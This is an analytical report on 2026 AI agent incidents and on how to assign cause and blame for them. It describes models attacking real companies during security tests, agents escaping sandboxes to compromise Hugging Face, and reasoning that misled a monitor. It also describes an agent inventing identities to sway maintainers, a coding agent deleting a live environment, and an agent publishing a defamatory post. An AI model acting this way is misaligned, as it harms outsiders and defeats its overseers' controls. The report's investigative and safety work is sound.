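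The internal research model looked much worse in replays than it had in July. Researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognised a real company, and it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the earlier stop that had encouraged Anthropic may have been luck. But when the researchers told the model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. Giving the model a working exit would have taken Anthropic very little effort.

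Better log monitoring might not have caught Mythos 5. Anthropic ran the transcript through one of its automated monitors, another AI model that looks for dangerous behaviour, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Anthropic's training choices also influenced how Mythos 5 behaved. The company made two versions. The first practised on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The second was trained without those tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second much more usable, and Anthropic released it even though it did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more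 of them had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic has not found a single root cause, so leaving them out explains only part of what the model did.

### Trying the same situation on newer models

Anthropic next built a test with a realistic imitation of the internet and a flag that no model could reach by permitted means. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82%. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Age alone does not explain the differences, because the rate was 22% for Opus 4.7 and only 12% for Claude Sonnet 5.

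These figures do not measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work, because an AI auditor ran the tests and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic does not know how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits.

The test is also limited because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. If the auditor's imitation was unconvincing, some of those runs show a model correctly spotting a fake. But Mythos 5 wrote the same thing on the real internet, and a model that treats being in a simulation as permission is dangerous when it is wrong. The experiment is good evidence that the newer models are less inclined to behave this way than Mythos 5, but it is a poor guide to how they would behave towards a real company.

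### Supplier error or mistaken identity

Irregular does not think the incident reveals anything notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any particular model. It argues that most leading models could have broken into the real website because the site lacked common protections. That is a sound point about capability, but it does not address whether a model should have attacked the site, which is the question Anthropic's experiments were about.

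*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) makes a stronger case for looking at the supplier. Reporters had treated the break-ins as separate failures by four companies until Irregular confirmed that they were one issue. A faulty test environment used by all four developers suggests poor management of a supplier, whereas four independent losses of control would have suggested something about AI. A model that attacks targets it treats as part of an exercise is also carrying out its assigned task.

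This convincingly explains why the incidents happened at the same time, but it explains the models' behaviour much less convincingly, because they responded differently to the same opportunity created by a shared fault. Nearly all runs in Irregular's environment stayed inside it. In the runs that did not, Opus 4.7 continued after it had identified the company as real, and Mythos 5 continued despite evidence that other copies of it could interpret correctly.

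Google called its case "mistaken identity". Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google's security vice president, Heather Adkins, said Gemini had acted appropriately because it took the websites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Google found no damage to the companies. Three stops out of three are better evidence of caution than the single stop that Anthropic relied on in July. However, Gemini stopped only after breaking in, and Google did not explain in its statement what signs of a real company Gemini had passed by then.

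Anthropic gave much the same explanation in July and then changed its mind after replaying the transcripts. The reports on Google's case describe no comparable experiments. Gemini may have made an honest mistake each time, but an outsider cannot tell that from the fact that it stopped.

How a company classifies an incident can also determine whether the public hears about it. Irregular notified the developers in late July. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all made statements by early August, but Google confirmed its case only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google had not disclosed the break-ins at three companies earlier because it did not consider them misalignment.

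Some of the coverage instead exaggerated what Gemini did. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, correctly identifies the testing partner's misconfiguration, but "escaped" suggests that Gemini overcame a barrier, when in fact it used a connection that somebody had left open.

### The OpenAI models that broke out

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI research model escaped an isolated environment inside OpenAI where they were taking security tests. Many copies ran as separate agents, which exploited previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material that would help them solve their tests.

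Staff had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on a shared service and getting online when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. According to OpenAI, responders correctly traced the activity to a security test whose agents were using the shared service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

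A week later, the overloaded service went down, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff removed the service from use, closed the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents began getting online by a different method, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July.

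On 27 June, the responders knew which agents were involved and roughly what they were doing, but misunderstood what the activity meant. An attack may have looked normal to them during an attack exercise, and Irregular's logs were hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the message board's importance even after the July outage, and it accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

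Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents had coordinated their attack over several days. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Anthropic found no such cooperation in its own incidents, where each copy of Claude worked alone.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the OpenAI case, with easily exploited flaws so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. None of Anthropic's released models attacked the imitation Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat for higher scores attacked it in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding cheating in training can make such an attack more likely, though it does not establish what caused the real one.

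### The British test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave models internet access deliberately, not through a faulty setting, during a capture-the-flag exercise. It also turned off the developers' safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

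The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across models from Anthropic and OpenAI. ComplexDiscovery describes the most serious, in which Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the volunteers who maintain a real open-source project. The attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. No model escaped its sandbox, because the institute's limits allowed internet access.

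The institute meant to give the models internet access, so this was not a misconfiguration. It chose to rely on the models to stay within the exercise, and some did not. Such access was standard in its security tests at the time, but the institute has since ended that practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* draws the same distinction between the two events. The distinction affects the remedy, because closing an accidental connection would have prevented the Irregular incidents, but testers who need a live connection have to control what the model does with it.

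### The arithmetic of rare failures

Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. That sounds reassuring until one considers how many simulations there are. Suppose that each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a real company, and that the runs are independent. The chance that one run stays inside is 0.9999. The chance that 10,000 runs all do is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one break-in is therefore:

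1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The chance of at least one failure of this kind is about 10% in 1,000 runs and over 99% in 50,000. A developer that tests several models a year, with thousands of runs for each, should therefore expect such a failure eventually and plan for it. A reviewer who reads a random sample of 100 transcripts would almost certainly miss it.

The true rate could be well above or below 1 in 10,000. Irregular gives only an upper limit and does not publish the counts behind it. Anthropic's July figures, six runs out of 141,006, give a rate of about 1 in 23,500, which would make the chance of a break-in over 10,000 runs about 35%. But those 141,006 runs covered many different tests, and in some of them a real company may never have looked like the target. Four of the six runs came from a single test. Its rate would be 1 in 250 if Anthropic had run it 1,000 times, but Anthropic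 has not published how many times it ran that test.

The number of failures is also uncertain, because an unauthorised break-in looks much like the permitted attacks around it. Anthropic's first search missed an incident. Its second, much larger search makes it less likely that other serious incidents were missed, but it covered only Anthropic's own transcripts.

The runs are not independent either. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company four times because all four runs contained the same coincidence of names. When failures cluster like this, the chance of having none is higher than a calculation that assumes independence would give, but a faulty test is likely to produce several failures at once.

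The rate also depends heavily on the model and the conditions. In the British test, Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs, about one in five. The institute counted a broader range of actions than break-ins, so its figure is not directly comparable with the 1 in 10,000 rate. Even so, a tester who assumed that rate applied to AI models in general would have been badly unprepared for Mythos 5.

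## Separating human causes from the agent's own

In December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, stopped working after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The same reasoning would clear the agent that deleted PocketOS's database and the models in Irregular's tests, because faulty access contributed to those incidents too.

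### The Kiro outage

The *Financial Times* reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, they said the interruption lasted 13 hours and began when Kiro chose to delete and rebuild an environment. AWS reportedly treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers made the change without a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. A senior employee said there had been at least two such outages, both small "but entirely foreseeable".

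Amazon replied that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one geographic region. It said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could cause the same problem. It also rejected as "entirely false" the claim that a second event had affected AWS. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. Amazon did not dispute the report that Kiro deleted the environment.

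### From "could have" to "would have"

Amazon's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody had misconfigured the access controls.
2. Any other tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same outage with that access.
3. Therefore the agent was not the cause.

The first premise is plausible but incomplete. If the people responsible meant the engineer to have narrower permissions, the access was a misconfiguration. But if the *Financial Times* is right, AWS had also chosen to let agents inherit their users' permissions, which is a policy rather than an error. "User error" is also imprecise, because engineers in large companies do not usually set their own permissions. And if Kiro by default asks before acting, either somebody approved the deletion or somebody had changed the setting, and Amazon has not explained which.

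After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and trained its staff. The Decoder suggests that these measures cast doubt on the claim of simple user error. They seem weak evidence either way, since a company would want peer review whether it was worried about mistakes by engineers or by agents.

The second premise is true, but it establishes little, because "could" describes only what the permissions allow, and they allow the same actions whoever holds them. Whether the agent made a difference depends on how likely it was to delete a live environment, compared with whoever would otherwise have done the job. If an engineer facing the same fault would choose deletion once in 1,000 times and an agent once in 20, using the agent makes the outage 50 times as likely, even though either could have caused it.

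Those numbers are hypothetical, and Amazon has not published real ones. Amazon did say it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is closer to the right question. That would be good evidence if Amazon had counted mistakes per task with and without agents, but it gave no figures.

Replaying a recorded session with a different model is one way to test what another agent would have done. Anthropic did this with its own incidents, letting nine models take one turn from points just before the original model did something harmful. At the point where Mythos 5 originally committed to uploading a malicious package, it held back in about 23% of replays, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back every time.

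The result was different at a decision point in the internal research model's session, where Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. A company therefore cannot settle the question by citing a model's general record. These replays are a rough test, because each model took only one turn, continuing from another model's earlier actions.

### When two causes are both necessary

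Even if both of Amazon's premises were true, its conclusion would not follow. Lawyers and accident investigators often use a "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without a particular factor. If somebody drops a lit match in a barn full of dry hay and the barn burns down, both the match and the hay pass the test, because the fire would not have happened without either of them. Identifying one cause therefore does not rule out the other.

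If the reports are accurate, the Kiro outage had the same structure. AWS's systems would have blocked the deletion if the permissions had been narrower, and the excess permissions would have done no damage that day if the agent had chosen a different repair. The explanation "user error, not AI" presents these two causes as alternatives, although both were necessary.

Anthropic accepts both kinds of cause for its own incidents, describing the configuration error as the proximate cause and the models' misaligned behaviour as a second failure that the error exposed. It believes that isolating the tests would have prevented the incidents and that Claude should behave well even when other protections fail. These beliefs are consistent, and Amazon could have taken a similar view.

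The but-for test has known weaknesses. It can miss a cause when another would have been enough to produce the same harm. If an agent can find two tokens that each permit it to delete a database, removing either one would not save the data, so neither token passes the test. The test also counts too many things as causes, since the outage would not have happened if AWS had never built Cost Explorer. And it gives only a yes-or-no answer, although an agent may act differently each time it meets the same situation. For agents, it is often more useful to look for contributing causes, which are factors whose removal would have prevented the harm or made it less likely or smaller.

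### Dividing a risk between the setting and the model

Anthropic's replication of the faulty security test illustrates how two contributing causes combine. With access to an imitation internet, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. This illustration assumes that every model's rate would have been zero in a properly isolated test, which Anthropic did not measure.

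| | Isolated test (assumed) | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 0% | 30% |
| Mythos 5 | 0% | 80% |

Starting from Mythos 5 with open access, isolating the test removes all 80 percentage points of risk. Switching to the newer model while leaving the connection open removes 50. These add up to more than 80 because 50 of the points depend on both the open connection and Mythos 5's greater willingness to do harm. Either change removes those 50 points, so adding the effects counts them twice.

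The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a total without double counting. It introduces the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. With two factors, there are two orders, both starting from the newer model in an isolated test:

- **Connection first:** opening the connection raises the rate from 0% to 30%, and switching to Mythos 5 raises it from 30% to 80%. The setting adds 30 points and the model 50.
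- **Model first:** switching to Mythos 5 leaves the rate at 0%, and opening the connection raises it to 80%. The setting adds 80 points and the model none.

The averages are:

Setting: (30 + 80) ÷ 2 = 55 points

Model: (50 + 0) ÷ 2 = 25 points

These add up to 80, as they should. But weighting the two orders equally is only a convention. The original figures of 80 and 50 are better for deciding what to fix, because they estimate what each remedy would achieve by itself. The split is more useful for comparing causes across many incidents, where double counting would distort the totals.

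### How the baseline drives the split

The result also depends on which model stands in for Mythos 5. Anthropic tested several others in the same scenario, and each gives a different split of the same 80 points:

| Model used for comparison | Its rate with open access | Setting's share | Mythos 5's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model that never does harm | 0% | 40 points | 40 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 46 points | 34 points |
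| Newer models | About 30% | 55 points | 25 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 59.5 points | 20.5 points |
| Imaginary model just like Mythos 5 | 80% | 80 points | 0 points |

Mythos 5 looks better when it is compared with a worse model. Amazon's argument uses the baseline in the bottom row. If any other tool or person with the same access would have done the same thing, the access accounts for the whole risk. If the baseline is a careful engineer who would never delete a live environment to fix a fault, the agent would account for a substantial share of the risk.

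The split also depends on the assumption about isolation. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its sandbox in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Such attempts do not always succeed, but OpenAI's models did break out of an isolated environment in July 2026. If Mythos 5 got out and did harm in 10% of isolated runs, and Mythos 5.1 never did, the split would change from 55 and 25 to 50 and 30.

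An analyst can also change the result by counting the human causes differently. Suppose the harm required an open connection, a prompt that set no limits on where to look, and a model that would take the harmful action, and that removing any one of them would have prevented it. The Shapley method gives each about 27 points, so the two human causes account for about 53 of the 80. If the analyst treats the connection and the prompt as one factor called "test setup", the human share of the same incident falls to 40.

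Choosing a baseline also means deciding what people should have done. Irregular's customers expected isolation, so the open connection counts as a departure from normal. The UK AI Security Institute gave models internet access on purpose. If open access is the baseline, it no longer counts as a cause, and the only question is why Mythos 5 did 50 points worse than the newer model.

The rates come from a test designed to draw out bad behaviour, so the split does not measure the real incidents. A share of risk is also different from a share of blame, which depends on what each party knew and what duties it had to others.

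### The records an investigator needs

Investigators can identify causes without giving each a percentage. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's error. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- **System factors** are stable features of the agent, such as its training data, training methods, system prompt and harness.
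- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, and include the task's wording, the tools and the information available.
- **Cognitive errors** are observable flaws in how the agent notices, understands, decides or acts.

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but contextual and system factors help to produce them. In the Kiro case, the excess permissions would be a contextual factor, and any tendency towards drastic repairs that came from training would be a system factor. Choosing deletion without properly considering a gentler repair would be a cognitive error in decision-making. An investigator using this method would look for all three and would not have to choose between blaming the user and blaming the AI.

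Finding them takes records that outsiders rarely see. Ezell and colleagues list activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools. For the Kiro outage, such records could answer the questions that the public accounts leave open:

| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the engineers ask Kiro to do? | User and system prompts |
| Did Kiro ask for approval, and did anyone give it? | Harness logs and permission settings |
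| Whose permissions did it use, and how did it get them? | Records of credentials and tool access |
| Did it consider other repairs? | The model's written reasoning and its actions |
| Had the agent's behaviour changed recently? | Change logs for the model and the harness |

Amazon wrote an internal report on the outage, according to the *Financial Times*. If that report uses such records, it could settle much of the dispute, but the public has only Amazon's summary.

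Records can also disappear before anyone knows they matter. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers could arrange for no storage. Anthropic's security tests attacked outsiders for about six months before the company noticed. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the records of the earliest attacks. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that a company can extend when an investigation requires it, with longer storage for risky work such as financial decisions. They accept that keeping records longer takes more storage and reduces privacy.

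The three groups don't account well for human intent. They cover outsiders who poison training data or plant instructions on a web page, but not an operator who deliberately gives the agent a clear, harmful order. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* uses the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt as an example of a system prompt that can "inadvertently" encourage bad behaviour. But somebody deliberately wrote that edit to make Grok respond in a specific way on a political topic, though they probably didn't intend the replies that raised South Africa in unrelated conversations.

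Supervision failures are also hard to classify. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite has a separate level for unsafe supervision, but their own categories have no equivalent for a person who approves a dangerous command without reading it.

Agent logs are limited evidence of intent because they record what somebody typed but not why. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing anonymised user identifiers, which protects staff but makes an insider harder to find. An investigator who suspects an insider would also need evidence from outside the agent, such as messages between colleagues, payments or the history of who edited a setting.

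### Inferring human control from timing

Outsiders who can't see an agent's logs have to rely on its public behaviour. They had plenty of it in early 2026, when tens of thousands of agents joined Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents. The agents debated their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Many observers thought this showed what AI agents do when left to themselves.

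In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' influence. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, whose "heartbeat" wakes an agent at set intervals, at least four hours apart on Moltbook, to read the site and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post fairly regularly, while a person prompting it would make the timing erratic.

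The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours give about 0.1. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give well above 1. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as leaning autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

Only 9,838 of 55,932 accounts had made the five posts needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% leaned autonomous, 54.8% counted as human-influenced and 29.9% fell between. Li concluded that people were behind most of the content that had caused alarm.

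Moltbook went offline on 31 January after researchers found its database unprotected, and when it returned on 3 February every agent needed new credentials. Li used this unplanned shutdown as a check, expecting accounts run by people to come back at a different time from those left on a schedule. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

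This check is weaker than it looks because Li gives contradictory explanations of when regular agents returned. In one place, Li says they returned late because their owners had to notice the outage and log them in again. In another, Li says regular posting rose over the first three days because these agents needed no manual setup and came back before people did. The two figures being explained cover different periods and could both be right.

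The outage may also have distorted the scores. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the study are about 68 hours apart. The stated method removes gaps shorter than one second, and Li does not mention removing the outage. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for fourteen days, except during a 68-hour outage, would score about 1.6 and count as human-influenced. This may partly explain why 39.3% of accounts scored as regular between 7 and 10 February, a period with no outage.

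Irregular timing is not reliable evidence of human control, because an agent that wakes every four hours may skip a turn when it finds nothing worth answering, or its owner's computer may be switched off. Regular timing does not prove independence either, because a person can write an agent's opinions in advance and have the agent post them on a schedule. Li found four accounts that produced about a third of the comments collected in the first part of the study, typically 12 seconds apart when they answered the same post. Li treats this mechanical timing as a sign of a human-run script.

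Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin on which to test the method, and finding no significant association between timing and promotional language or other signs of human involvement in the posts' content. The finding that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous account is also weakly supported, because Li could score the first poster for only four of the six themes. If those four were drawn at random from accounts of which 15.3% were regular, the chance that none would be regular is about 51% (0.847⁴).

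Other evidence still points to substantial human involvement. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis which found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. Li reports that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, and that the exposed database let anyone post as any agent. This is reason to doubt that the agents came up with Crustafarianism unprompted. But the 54.8% figure is the share of scored accounts with irregular timing, which is a poor estimate of how many had a person directing them.

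### The agent that attacked a programmer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh considers the post, which was about 1,100 words long, defamatory.

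At first, outsiders could see only what the agent did in public. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's site The Shamblog, sets out the agent's activity on GitHub. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that it was running by itself. But a person could have sent it one instruction during that time without disturbing the pattern. Shambaugh also sorted the activity by time of day and decided that the results mostly reflected when American users were awake, because the agent was often replying to them. The same could be true of the business-hours peaks on Moltbook.

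The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that they called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. They had run the agent using OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine and switched between several AI models.

The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file where OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, "call things out" and champion free speech, as well as the line "Don't stand down". It also included an instruction not to be "an asshole" and contained no instruction to attack anyone.

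The post looks like a plausible, if extreme, response to the file's instructions about never backing down. Without the file, a reader might have blamed the model for attacking a stranger over a routine rejection. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it used none of the elaborate tricks that people usually need to make a model misbehave.

But the file leaves several important questions unanswered:

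- **Who wrote it?** It invited the agent to update it, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. Some lines contain human-looking spelling mistakes, while others read like AI writing.
- **Was it the version in use?** The agent had published a matching copy, but without the last few lines. Both copies appeared after the attack.
- **Did the operator send other instructions?** They said they did not order the attack or read it before publication, and that they usually sent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". One sentence of their statement says that they "did tell it what to say", apparently because the word "not" is missing. No private logs are available to check.
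- **Did the file make the difference?** Nobody has published a comparison showing how the same model would have responded to the rejection with OpenClaw's standard file.

Shambaugh, the target of the attack, gives odds of 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that its operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person pretending to be an AI wrote it. These are careful personal estimates. As background for the last possibility, The Shamblog cites Li's study as finding that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. But Li's figure describes irregular timing among the scored accounts, and does not measure how many were people posing as bots.

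Even the 75% covers two different human causes. If the operator wrote the combative lines, they chose the settings, perhaps wrongly believing that the agent would only become more confident about code. If the agent added them, the file had become misconfigured, though the operator had let the agent edit it without keeping track of the changes. The operator's conduct afterwards is clearer, since they told the agent that it "should act more professional" and left it running for six days.

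An experiment could separate some of these causes. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a study of thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook. The study varied only SOUL.md between agents in one part, only the model in another, and only the file of operating rules in a third. Because of what happened with MJ Rathbun, the researchers did not let any agent edit its own SOUL.md. However, the models differ in how much text they can process at once, so changing the model also changes how much of its past an agent can take into account.

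Running the Rathbun file and the standard file many times against the same rejected contribution would show how much the wording mattered, but not whether the operator typed an order that day.

Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario hardly matters, because an agent that can drift into publishing an attack shows how easily somebody could order one. That is true for potential targets, but the scenario matters more to an operator trying to prevent a repeat. Making the agent's personality file read-only would have stopped the agent from rewriting it, but would not have removed combative lines the operator wrote or prevented an attack the operator requested.

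## Who answers for harm that a person and an agent cause together

Once investigators know what caused a harm, people still have to decide whom to blame and who should pay. These are separate questions, and they often have different answers.

### Cause, blame and compensation

Someone causes a harm if their action or failure to act contributes to it. They are to blame if they did wrong in causing it, for example through malice or carelessness. They owe compensation if the law requires them to pay for the loss.

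Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to send documents to tenants. The agent prepares a message with a tenant's bank statements attached. A clerk checks the recipient's name on the screen and approves the message, but a fault makes the screen show the wrong name, and the statements go to a stranger. An IT manager has known about the fault for a month and told nobody.

The clerk's approval helped to cause the leak, but the clerk checked properly and did nothing wrong. The manager is to blame. The tenant can claim against the agency, because employers generally have to pay for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of their work, even if the owners were not at fault. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The agent also helped to cause the leak, but it has no money and courts do not treat it as a person whom anyone can sue.

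### The case for holding the nearest person responsible

There is a case for holding the person who typed the request or clicked "approve" responsible for an accident. That person had authority over the agent and could have checked what it was about to do, while the developer was not there to see it. People who expect to answer for an agent's mistakes also have a reason to supervise it more carefully.

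Each of these reasons depends on the facts of the case. Summer Yue had full authority over the agent that deleted her email, but her messages did not stop it. An approver can check a command only if the harness displays it in a form they understand. Liability makes people more careful only where care is possible, and the threat of it is unlikely to keep somebody alert for long once hundreds of approval requests have worn them down.

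The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a different test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which puts the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. Suppose a hosting company has 20,000 customers who use agents, and each customer has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year that an agent will delete data worth $40,000. The expected loss is $20 per customer per year, or $400,000 in total.

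If reading every command takes a customer ten hours a year, at $60 an hour, it costs $600 to avoid an expected loss of $20. A sensible customer would not do it, even if they were liable for the whole loss. The hosting company could spend $50,000 once on a delay that makes deletions reversible, and making the company liable would give it a reason to do so.

The result depends on the options available. If a customer could keep a separate backup for $10 a year, they should, at least until the delay exists. The nearest person is sometimes the right one to hold responsible, but nearness is a poor guide to who could have prevented the harm.

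### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

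One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the command to close the valve, whether or not the valve had closed, so the operators believed it was shut. They made serious errors afterwards, but they were working from misleading information. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in a situation that years of automated flying had given them little practice in handling.

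In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its lack of measures against the inattention that automation encourages. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

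The driver was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job and she could have braked. Elish's idea is therefore most useful as a warning against placing too much of the blame on one person. Only the driver faced a criminal charge, although Uber had built a system that relied on one person staying alert through many uneventful hours.

When an agent causes harm, the person who approved its actions is the most likely crumple zone, taking the blame despite having little control. A company can add an approval step, give the approver 300 commands to read in a morning, and later produce a log showing that this person approved them. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar pattern in American software policy, where some providers made their users responsible for managing risk. They warn that this weakens safety when the people responsible lack practical control.

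### Just culture

Blaming the system can also cause problems. If an accident has eight contributors, each can blame the other seven. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make it worse because different organisations supply the model, the tools and the settings. An administrator who expects the supplier to take the blame for any loss also has less reason to test the backups.

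Aviation and medicine have tried to address both dangers with what they call a just culture. A 2014 EU regulation on reporting aviation incidents defines it as one that does not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The engineer David Marx set out a version for hospitals in 2001. Managers console a person who made an honest error, coach one who drifted into a risky habit, and discipline one who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk, while sabotage is a matter for the police.

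Applied to agents, this approach would treat three administrators differently even if each had caused the same deletion:

- One pasted in the wrong key, an honest slip. The company should make the keys harder to confuse.
- One knew that the agent could destroy customer records, had a safe test copy available and ignored it to save ten minutes. That is reckless and deserves discipline.
- One wanted the records gone. That is sabotage.

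Blame is harder to assign when an engineer switches off approvals because the whole team does. Investigators in aviation and healthcare often use a substitution test, in which they ask whether a similarly trained colleague would have done the same in that situation. If most would have, punishing one person will not prevent the next accident. But a bad habit can pass this test just because it is common, so managers who let the habit spread should answer for doing so.

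The practical argument for just culture is that organisations learn about errors mainly from the people who make them. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976 and has collected more than two million reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The number of reports is good evidence that people will report when they feel safe, though it does not show how many accidents the reports prevented. Developers and deployers of AI agents need similar candour from their employees, because an employee who fears dismissal can say that the agent acted by itself, or delete the log.

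Sidney Dekker, a former pilot who studies safety, objects that the line between error and recklessness is somebody's judgement rather than a fact investigators can discover. The person who draws it usually knows how badly things turned out, and is often a manager with a reason to blame more junior staff. An outside reviewer can reduce this problem. Just culture also doesn't settle the question of compensation, since a customer whose data is gone has lost the same amount whether the administrator was careless or unlucky.

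### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act assigns duties before any harm occurs. It distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed and puts it on the market under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Most of the relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess students or act as safety components in certain products.

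The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from August 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Timeline* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
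| Support the AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | Providers and deployers, whatever the risk level | Yes |
| Supply instructions for use that explain the system's abilities and limits (Article 13) | Providers of high-risk systems | No |
| Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | No |
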